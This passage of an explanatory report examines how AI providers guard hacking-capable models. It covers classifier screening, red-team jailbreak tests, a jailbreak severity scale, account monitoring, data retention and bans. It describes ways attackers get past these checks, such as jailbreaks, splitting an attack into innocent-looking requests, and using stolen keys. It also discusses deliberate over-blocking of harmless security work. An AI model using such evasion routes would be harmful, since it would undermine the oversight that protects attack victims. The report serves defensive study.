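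Open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain, has gone much more slowly. By late May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic (2026) published these totals on its public dashboard for 2 November, covering flaws of every severity:

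| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 629 |

The reported total includes 3,225 flaws that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside review, and some of these may be false alarms. About one reported flaw in eight had a patch. The dashboard had shown 421 patches in late August, so the recent pace was about 21 a week. Patching the remaining 4,458 would take about four years at that rate. The real wait may be shorter, since Anthropic has said it probably misses some fixes and maintainers will decide that some reports need no fix. But the weights of a comparable model became public in the same month as these totals, when most of the reported flaws had no known patch.

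Outsiders have had trouble checking the figures. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the August dashboard with Anthropic's own detailed ledger and found that the ledger listed only 202 fixes. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. He also found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. If the maintainers are right, both the backlog and the original list of discoveries are less dangerous than their size suggests.

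Defenders don't always need a restricted model to fix flaws quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was because those companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually have to wait for volunteers. The defenders' head start seems to depend at least as much on who does the repairs as on who gets the best model. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, which partly addresses this, but the fund provides credits for using Claude, which don't give volunteers more time to review fixes.

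### The days between a fix and its installation

The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if few people have installed it. On a company's centrally managed Windows machines, an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of devices, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Mythos Preview built all eight of its full Windows exploits within 18 hours.

Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw it repairs, and they no longer need a restricted model to exploit that flaw. In a controlled test, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026,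 *The Epoch Brief*).

Each fix permanently removes a flaw for the people who install it but exposes everyone else until they do. This weakens the case for giving defenders a head start but doesn't defeat it. Helping defenders find more flaws does the most good where updates arrive quickly and automatically. It can leave slower organisations worse off for a while, because an attacker who could never have found a flaw alone can now work it out from the fix.

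A run of critical disclosures in October became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert also thought that more people and money were going into patching behind the scenes, and took reports of overworked incident responders as a sign that the system was working. Those reports also suggest that skilled people have become the scarce resource. Restricting a model can give them more time, but it can't increase their number.

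## Screening requests with classifiers

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so Mythos's hacking abilities are kept from the general public mainly by screening individual requests. A safety classifier judges each request and the work the model does in response, whereas an access tier stays the same whatever the customer asks for. The classifier can therefore stop a thief using an honest company's API key, which an identity check can't, but it can't tell whether a tester has permission.

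### How Fable screens a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the company's two-stage screening. The first stage, a probe, screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes while producing each word. If the probe flags suspicious cyber activity, a separate language model trained as a classifier decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account.

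The reason for the two stages is probably to save compute. The probe reuses numbers that Fable has already computed, whereas running a second language model over every request would take a lot of compute. The probe can also be oversensitive, because the classifier checks every request the probe flags, though it doesn't check the ones the probe misses.

To train the classifier, Anthropic collected cyber exchanges that broke its rules and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then added attacks generated by automated red-teamers, which are AI systems that try to get past the safeguards. It gave long agentic tasks extra weight in the training data because they make widespread abuse possible.

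When a classifier blocks a request, most interfaces notify the user and switch to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, for the answer. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a benchmark of exploit writing, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic concludes that Fable gives attackers no uplift over Opus 4.8. This claim is narrower than saying that Fable can't help them. Opus 4.8 has weaker safeguards, and an attacker blocked on Fable can still try to get past those.

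### Four categories of request

Anthropic trains Fable's classifiers to sort cyber requests into four categories. The table shows how it intended Fable 5 to treat each one.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Developing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing an organisation's publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
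| Benign use | Installing security updates | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The prohibited activities help attackers far more than defenders, though some are still dual use. For example, defenders regularly practise evading security software to check whether their own would detect the attempt. Anthropic blocks this anyway because it is common in real attacks and can do great harm.

The high-risk dual use category includes the daily work of professional security testers, such as breaking into a system and moving through it. Anthropic says it will block these requests on Fable until it can better limit them to people it knows are legitimate. Testers who need this help must apply for a higher access tier. The categories exclude fraud, game cheating and cryptocurrency wallet theft, though Anthropic screens for some of these separately.

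Searching for flaws is the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic originally aimed to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models couldn't find, and to be more lenient about the rest. This principle is sensible but awkward to apply, because you can't know how hard a flaw is to find before it has been found.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a distinction that is easier to observe. Any customer may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. A company normally has the source code of its own products, while an attacker often has only the compiled version, so having the source code is weak evidence of a right to test the software. The evidence is even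 weaker for open-source software, because anyone can download the source code.

### The safety margin

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. These requests make up the safety margin, which includes much of the low-risk dual-use category. A request has to look very clearly safe to avoid being blocked. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the margin is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier Anthropic model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

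The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier usually gets help only with a request that Anthropic had blocked out of caution. According to Anthropic, a technique that Amazon researchers reported in June was a jailbreak of this kind. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Their report led to that month's export-control order. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also mistakenly blocks more requests during routine coding and debugging.

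Anthropic can narrow a margin later as its classifiers improve. It launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how it then rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what to allow and block, adding detailed exemptions for harmless uses. By September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions on Fable 5.1. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, although Fable 5.1 mistakenly blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5 had.

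### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than harmful ones if attacks are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. If its classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 1% of the harmless ones, it blocks 990 malicious requests and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

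Catching the last ten malicious requests would barely change the percentage of blocks that are correct. Reducing the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, because the classifier would then block only 999 harmless requests. Until then, the provider can't treat a single block as proof of bad intent, because banning everyone whose request was blocked would mostly ban honest people.

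Security professionals are wrongly blocked more often than other customers because their work looks like an attack. Suppose that verified professionals send 50,000 of the million requests, 10 of them malicious, and receive 5,000 of the 9,990 wrong blocks. If the provider screens this group less strictly, suppose it wrongly blocks 500 of their requests instead of 5,000, but catches only 5 of the 10 malicious ones instead of all 10. Across all customers, wrong blocks then fall from 9,990 to 5,490, while missed malicious requests rise from 10 to 15.

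Most providers would probably accept that tradeoff, but it depends on keeping attackers out of the verified group. If attackers send 200 of the 1,000 malicious requests from verified accounts they stole or got by lying, the looser screening misses 100 of those. Another 8 get through from unverified accounts, for a total of 108 instead of 15.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that standard screening can block a lot of defensive work. In one test, GPT‑5.6 Sol was asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which defenders use to check whether a flaw is real and how urgently it needs fixing. The model completed 5% of these tasks with standard access and 90% with the looser settings of Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, the figure rose from 8% to 66%.

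Real figures for mistaken blocks are harder to find. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a measure of the error rate. A session can also contain many requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator thezvi accepts that the vast majority of requests aren't malicious and wants the figure much lower. But he argues that the practical alternative to being sent back to Opus 5% of the time was using Opus all the time.

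Pogorelec reports that in early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is compatible with the fall in blocks. In the invented example, a 60% cut would remove 6,588 of the 10,980 blocks, and all of those could have been mistakes, because 9,990 of the original blocks were. However, a classifier that had become worse at recognising attacks would also block fewer requests. Users benefit from fewer blocks, but only attempts to break the safeguards can show whether they are still as strong.

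### OpenAI's screening

OpenAI's system is similar. A fast classifier checks whether messages concern cybersecurity or dangerous biology and chemistry, and passes those that do to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. This model classifies the type of threat, if any, that a response poses, and blocks high-risk responses. For users outside the trusted-access programme, the system also restricts agents' large-scale searches for flaws and the development of exploits that work in combination.

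For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output and runs a separate check, then blocks the answer or lets it continue depending on the result. OpenAI has to train separate detectors for each model because patterns of activity differ between models.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse high-risk accounts most of the dual-use work it would normally do, and monitoring of these accounts covers more context. This is the opposite of a trusted-access tier. It lets OpenAI respond to a suspicious customer without banning someone who may be honest, but an honest researcher whom OpenAI has misjudged would find the model much less useful.

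### How the safeguards held up in tests

Anthropic distinguishes jailbreaks that unlock one task from universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all cyber tasks. An attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak at every stage of an intrusion and against many victims. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, but doesn't expect them to be perfect.

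To test this, it wrote a set of realistic attack tasks that Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 could usually complete, so if a tester failed to complete one, the reason was probably the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. The main results before the launch of Fable 5 were as follows.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked on single tasks |
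| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step work; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns for each attempt | 5% of tasks completed |

The 1,000 hours in the public bounty are weaker evidence than they sound. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and only the smaller private bounty used Fable itself. Public participants also couldn't connect their own software to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

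Anthropic's automated attacker didn't have the second of these handicaps. It could try something else after a block, yet it completed only 5% of the tasks on Fable. The same attacker completed 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. This is good evidence that Fable's screening was much stronger than its predecessors'. The results are less reassuring about what happens to blocked requests, because Opus 4.8 answers them.

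AISI's findings give the most reason for caution. Its testers made progress within hours and were still improving their method when Fable went on sale. AISI warned against judging the safeguards' strength by how long it took, because it had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. Another outside tester, Trajectory Labs, needed five days to adapt an existing approach to the launch version of the safeguards. It then got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in Firefox with those safeguards in place, but it found no universal jailbreak.

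According to Anthropic, nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by 30 June. In September the company reported no evidence of a *critical-severity* jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. The two claims differ slightly, because Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack. A universal jailbreak that took experts months to develop and stayed secret might not count as critical.

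Outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding one. The security company Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try to get answers to 200 harmful or dual-use questions. It got useful answers to two, both dual-use. On Anthropic's own updated test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks for GPT‑5.6. Its estimate of 200,000 hours for Astra covers only one part of the automated testing, so the two totals aren't comparable. The searches on Astra found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage over ordinary attackers because they could read the model's private reasoning and the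 internal safeguard policies.

Four outside firms also tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The criteria consider how well the model still works after a jailbreak, since a trick that gets past the safeguards may also make the model worse at the task. That makes sense for judging danger, but the firms may still have found jailbreaks that didn't meet the criteria.

The two companies' results can't show whose safeguards are stronger. They used different tasks, gave testers different kinds of access and counted successes differently.

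### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

When a provider learns of a new jailbreak, it has to decide how urgently to respond, and governments have to decide whether to step in. After the dispute over the Amazon report, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for informational findings, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

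A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth measures how many different targets and tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A published one gets the full score.

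The sum of the scores gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had exposed a critical, previously unknown flaw in widely used software, or if nobody could fix the jailbreak soon.

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero there ends the assessment at CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at the time would have counted as severe, but one that does so today rates CJS-0 because every scanner can find it.

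A severity rating can therefore go out of date even if nobody fixes the jailbreak. For example, when the files of Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in November, attackers could download a model that doesn't refuse and has an ability to attack simulated networks comparable to Mythos 5's. A jailbreak that gave access only to that ability in Mythos 5 would then have become less severe.

The same reasoning makes the Amazon finding look minor. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration as Fable. Anthropic benefits from a scale that rates its own incident low, but other people can check the comparison by giving those models the same task. The scale is harder to apply to a jailbreak that reveals something new, because an assessor would have to show that no available tool could have found it.

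### When each request looks innocent

An honest developer might also request many of the small technical tasks that make up an intrusion like the 2025 espionage campaign. A classifier that allows one of these tasks has arguably judged that request correctly, even though the intrusion as a whole is a crime.

Stricter screening can't single out an attacker who divides a project into tasks that all look harmless. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and the attacker divides the project into 20 such tasks. If the classifier's errors are independent, it has about an 18% chance of flagging at least one of them. An honest developer who makes 20 similar requests faces the same chance. A stricter setting would raise both figures, because nothing in the individual requests distinguishes the two people.

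Screening works better when the pieces of an attack appear in the same conversation. The testing firm 10a Labs tried for about 20 hours to get ransomware past Fable's safeguards and failed. It found that the classifiers detected more than risky keywords, including the wider pattern once enough pieces appeared together. In the exploit-writing benchmark, the safeguards flagged nearly every attempt, but only after 27 turns on average.

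However, an attacker can spread out the steps of an attack. In its planning for Astra, OpenAI assumes that users can combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools. Some steps may also go to another company's model, where the first provider can't see them.

In four sessions with Fable 5.1, testers at Trajectory Labs produced a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw after dividing up the work and using a weaker model for part of it. Anthropic says that the weaker model supplied the critical steps each time, and that it expects such models to do about as well unaided. If so, Fable added little. That holds only while weaker models can do the dangerous steps and help with the harmless-looking ones is easy to get elsewhere. A later model might be so much better at ordinary programming that its permitted help would make a real difference to an attack.

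OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that it has placed barriers along the whole chain, so getting one step past the safeguards isn't enough. This argument holds when some later step looks harmful on its own. If every step looks ordinary, the provider needs evidence from many requests taken together.

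## Monitoring accounts and cutting them off

Account monitoring involves checking many requests together for attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes each step of these attacks as looking like ordinary research.

### What a whole account can reveal

The order of tasks is one kind of evidence. Looking up a company's public systems, testing a login and sorting a customer database are all normal jobs, but together they look like an intrusion if the user has no obvious connection with the company. A long list of unrelated targets is also suspicious, though a penetration testing firm would have a legitimate reason for one. If an API key has only ever run a shop's customer-service assistant and is suddenly used to attack other companies, the attacker is probably not the key's owner.

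Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that its classifiers can detect only by analysing many requests together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate several accounts. It also notes that the wider context helps a provider recognise legitimate work. For example, a request for an exploit looks less worrying if the user has spent the past three weeks fixing flaws in the same program.

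Weak evidence adds up. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain pattern is ten times as common among attackers as among honest customers. An account with that pattern has about a 1% chance of being malicious. A second, unrelated pattern of the same strength raises the chance to about 9%, and a third raises it to about 50%.

Even then, if a provider banned every such account, half of its bans would be mistaken. In practice it would probably do worse, because the patterns are related. A professional tester might show all three during ordinary work. This is why a person usually reviews a serious case before the provider acts.

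### From a flag to a ban

Monitoring starts with automated systems, since no company could employ enough people to read everything its customers send. Anthropic says that, by default, its staff can't read stored conversations with its most capable models. Only a small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system has flagged the content, and a log they can't alter records each use.

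If the reviewer thinks the flag is right, investigators must work out which other accounts belong to the same people, whom they attacked and what they took. The best-documented example is the espionage campaign of 2025. The operators told Claude they were doing defensive testing, and Anthropic says this worked long enough to get the campaign started, until the sustained attack triggered detection. Anthropic's investigation took ten days, and the team used Claude to analyze the enormous amount of data from the case.

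Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them instead of waiting until it understood the full operation. An early ban stops one account from doing more damage, but it also warns the operators, who may abandon accounts that investigators haven't linked to them yet. Waiting would give investigators more information, but victims would still be under attack in the meantime.

During the same ten days, Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. These warnings matter because banning an attacker's account doesn't remove the attacker from the victim's network. Anthropic found evidence that the operators had handed their access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying. Those teams might never have had a Claude account to ban. Only the victims could shut them out, and to do that they had to know about the intrusion.

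After a case of misuse, a provider can watch for the same people. When Anthropic banned the group that included two undergraduates, it also added monitoring for related activity. After the 2025 campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

Anthropic has also become more open with outsiders. Its September 2026 report includes, for several cases, the technical traces that critics had found missing in 2025. Companies that have never dealt with Anthropic can use them to check their own systems.

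AI companies also receive information from outsiders. A tip from an investigative project led Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic, and the project's reporting independently confirmed who was involved. That was an influence operation, but hacking cases can also start from outside evidence. OpenAI (2025) describes banning a cluster of accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported on.

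### Hours to break in, weeks on a stolen key

The times published in the case reports measure different things. The table shows how long the attackers took beside how long they kept their access.

| Event | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| From one stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment | About 3 hours | Attack |
| Theft of thousands of credentials by agents | Under 6 hours | Attack |
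| Theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations | About 34 hours | Attack |
| Attacks on roughly 30 AI companies | About 4 days | Attack |
| Anthropic's investigation of the 2025 espionage campaign | 10 days | Response after detection |
| Outsiders' reported use of Mythos Preview | 2 weeks | Access |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates' use of one stolen key | About 3 weeks | Access |
| Politically motivated campaign run on stolen keys | 1 month | Access |

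Google reported the six-hour case. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud systems and assembled the agents there. The agents then fixed their own technical problems without an operator. Anthropic reports several breaches that took two or three hours.

Ten days is long enough for 80 three-hour breaches in a row, and attackers often work on several victims at once. This comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, which was banning accounts throughout those ten days. The three-hour figure also leaves out the time the attacker spent finding a stolen token. But Anthropic hasn't published how long the campaign ran before anyone noticed it, and the ten days don't include that time.

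The three weeks and the month aren't exact detection delays either, because Anthropic doesn't say when it first became suspicious, or whether the key's owner or the provider ended the access. Still, these periods show that attackers can keep using a stolen key for far longer than they need to break into a company.

Suppose an attacker breaks into one organisation a day, starting three hours after opening an account. If the provider bans the account after 21 days, there are 21 victims. Banning it after a week would spare 14 of them, a large benefit even though the provider acts only after the first break-in. Banning it after a day would spare six more. The provider can protect the first victim only by acting within three hours or noticing the attacker's preparations.

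Attackers sometimes prepare slowly enough for a provider to act first. In May 2026 Google announced that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes the attacker used AI to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this. The undergraduates' group had been researching new flaws for at least a month, so a provider would also have had time to act before some of its attacks. A provider has much less time when an attacker arrives with a stolen password and a public attack framework.

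Even when a provider steps in early, a lot may already have happened. Anthropic says it disrupted one network of about 70 fake news websites before the sites could build a real audience, but the network had already published at least 8,913 articles. Unread articles do little harm, but a stolen medical record can do harm even if the provider bans the thief an hour later, because the copy is already on the thief's own machine.

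After-the-fact monitoring can reduce the number of later victims, interrupt the sorting of stolen data, and help warn people who don't know their data was stolen. It can't prevent a fast first breach or recover what the attacker took.

### Why monitoring needs stored data

Many business customers have had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. Classifiers can still screen each request as it arrives, but the provider has few records to review for misuse that only becomes apparent across requests made over days or weeks.

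In June 2026, with the release of Fable 5, Anthropic stopped offering this arrangement by default on its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists every version of Fable and Mythos and sets a minimum retention period of 30 days. Anthropic then deletes the data automatically unless it is part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The rule also applies on other companies' cloud platforms. Consumer accounts didn't change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

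The 30-day rule doesn't cover Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the models in all of Anthropic's September hacking cases. Anthropic evidently had enough data under its ordinary terms to reconstruct those cases. But eligible organisations can still use the older models with zero data retention, so the strictest rule applies to the models with the least known misuse. That makes sense as a precaution against what Fable and Mythos could do, but less as a response to attacks so far.

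Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a form of trusted access, screens its members less strictly but requires them to let Anthropic retain data, so that it can detect members who turn out to be malicious. This is a reasonable exchange, since monitoring has to catch some of what the classifiers now let through.

However, an organisation that Anthropic has exempted from data retention on Fable or Mythos may use the programme with zero data retention until a replacement system is ready. Amazon's Bedrock platform doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags, which the programme requires by default, so Anthropic admits only those Bedrock customers who are exempt from retention. This excludes other Bedrock customers even if they are willing to have their data stored and reviewed. Anthropic presumably trusts the exempt organisations more, but it has the least evidence of what they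 do, so it is relying on its judgement of them.

OpenAI says that approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, and that a customer with both must set up an additional monitoring system before using GPT‑6 Cyber in a project with zero data retention.

### The confidentiality objection

Customers had good reasons to dislike the 30-day rule. Banks, law firms and drug companies follow rules about who may see certain information, such as privileged legal documents or reports of a medicine's side effects. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that letting another company hold sensitive data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported concerns about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

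Stored transcripts are a further risk for security firms. A month of transcripts from a penetration test could amount to a list of ways into a client's network, some not yet fixed, and anyone who broke into the system storing them would get that list.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* raised a different worry, that safety monitoring and potential government visibility were now "adjacent concepts." Authorities can demand the data that a provider keeps to catch hackers. Even a provider that promises not to browse its customers' conversations has to obey a valid court order, and Anthropic's policy makes an exception for legal requirements.

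Anthropic knew the rule would be unpopular. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which the company said retaining data posed real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not do the same, but was essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. In response to the privacy concern, Anthropic points to the limits on staff access and the deletion date, and says it has never trained its models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

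Those assurances didn't satisfy everyone, and both companies have since designed systems meant to continue the monitoring without giving the provider access to the data. In August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. The requests stay either on infrastructure the customer controls or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI receives the type and severity of a suspected problem, but not the conversation. It can act on that signal, and a customer who disagrees with the decision can choose to share more.

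Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards about two weeks later, after consulting more than 100 customers. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer's own staff to investigate, so no Anthropic employee has to read the data. As The Stack explained, Anthropic still requires monitoring, but customers gain control over where and how the data is kept. Eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention until they get the new system.

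Sending the flag to the customer works well when someone has stolen the customer's key, because the customer's security team can quickly find out whether its own staff were doing the work and can cancel the key. If the customer is itself the attacker, the flag goes to the suspect. Anthropic presumably expects this to be rare among the banks and large companies that helped design the system, but the arrangement would work poorly for a two-person security firm that was unknown a year ago.

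Keeping each customer's data separate may also make it harder to recognise one attacker using keys from several companies, because each company would have data on only part of the campaign. OpenAI's central signals might help connect the parts, although a category and a severity rating are much less informative than the conversations.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on this kind of infrastructure, argues that encryption and related technologies can give customers stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including how to handle appeals, incidents and software updates. To appeal a ban, for example, a customer may have to reveal the material the system was built to protect.

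### What a ban costs an attacker

A banned user loses the account, any money already paid into it and the time needed to arrange another. Someone who bought a disposable account may lose very little. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who planned to abandon their accounts anyway, so a ban on an account they had finished with took nothing from them.

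Banning a stolen key may stop the victim's software from working until the victim replaces the key. The thief can no longer use that key but may have others.

Attackers can also keep much of their work after a ban, because their agents often keep written records of a campaign. If attackers store those records on their own machines, they can resume the campaign from a new account. Changing providers takes some adjustment, but several public attack frameworks can already run on more than one company's model.

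OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a banned influence operation, probably Russian, came back, and that more and more of the groups OpenAI disrupted seemed to use several companies' models. The next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), says that attackers may use different models at different points in their work. When they do, a ban by one provider removes only part of the operation.

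Bans could hinder attackers more if providers told their competitors about groups they had just removed, because the competitors might then close those groups' next accounts sooner. This works only if the competitors can recognise a group from what they are told, and it doesn't stop the group from using open-weight models.

### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft report

OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing threat reports, and October 2025. The total includes scams, influence operations and surveillance as well as hacking, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's list of cyber cases. It also doesn't show what share of misuse OpenAI catches, because nobody knows how many networks OpenAI missed. OpenAI said at the time that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster and weren't gaining new offensive abilities from its models.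 The models have improved a great deal since then, so that finding from 2025 may no longer hold.

Google says it protects Gemini by using classifiers, building protections into the model and disabling malicious accounts. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* criticised the company for disabling accounts after detection instead of blocking misuse in real time, which gives attackers time to get something useful. Google's stated measures suggest that it does some of both, but the criticism still applies to any misuse the classifiers miss, as it does at every provider.

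Google can sometimes cut off more than an AI account because it also runs a large cloud business. SecurityBrief US describes an intruder who got into a victim's cloud environment, turned on AI services there and requested more computing power to run them. Google says it disrupted several of the campaigns described in the same report by disabling accounts and other assets, and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in November, says attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents, which gives defenders less time to respond.

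Microsoft contributed to the published cases by observing an attack from the targets' side. In July 2026, its threat-intelligence team described a method of infecting hotel guests' devices through the hotels' Wi-Fi. Two months later, Anthropic reported that the Russia-linked espionage group had used this method. Anthropic's report also covered the AI used in the operation, but because Microsoft had published first, defenders could start looking for the method earlier.

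### Why two checks miss more than expected

Providers often defend their safeguards as layers, so that one catches what another misses. How much this helps depends on *why* each layer fails.

Suppose 1,000 attackers try to use a model. An identity check misses 10% of them, and account monitoring misses 20%. If the failures are independent, monitoring misses 20% of the 100 attackers who got past the identity check. That leaves 20 attackers, or 2% of the original group.

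Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 attackers use accounts stolen from honest companies and get past both checks. The identity check approved the real owners long ago, and the thieves' activity is hidden among the owners'. If each check's overall miss rate stays the same, the identity check misses 50 of the other 950 attackers and monitoring misses 150 of them. If those failures are independent, about 8 of the 950 get past both checks. Adding the 50 thieves gives 58, nearly three times as many as before.

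A third check would widen the gap. If it also misses 10% of attackers, independently of the first two checks, it should cut the original 20 to 2. But if the same 50 thieves can defeat it too, about 50 attackers remain, however well it stops everyone else.

Monitoring can sometimes catch a thief using a stolen key, because it can detect a sudden change in how the key is used. But a good reputation can make both the initial approval and the monitoring fail. If a well-known security firm's account starts probing networks, the reviewer sees a verified tester doing ordinary testing, and the earlier approval makes the activity less likely to raise suspicion.

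The firm can judge better because it knows which clients it has this week and which staff are working for them. A thief can't change those facts by stealing a key, so a quick call to the firm's security team may catch someone whom another automated check would have let through.

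## Rate limits and short-lived credentials

Rate limits and expiring keys restrict how much anyone can do with one account or one credential (a key, password or open session that grants access). Unlike identity checks, classifiers and account monitoring, they don't require telling attackers from honest customers, so they still help when neither the provider nor the owner knows about a theft.

### How much a stolen key is worth

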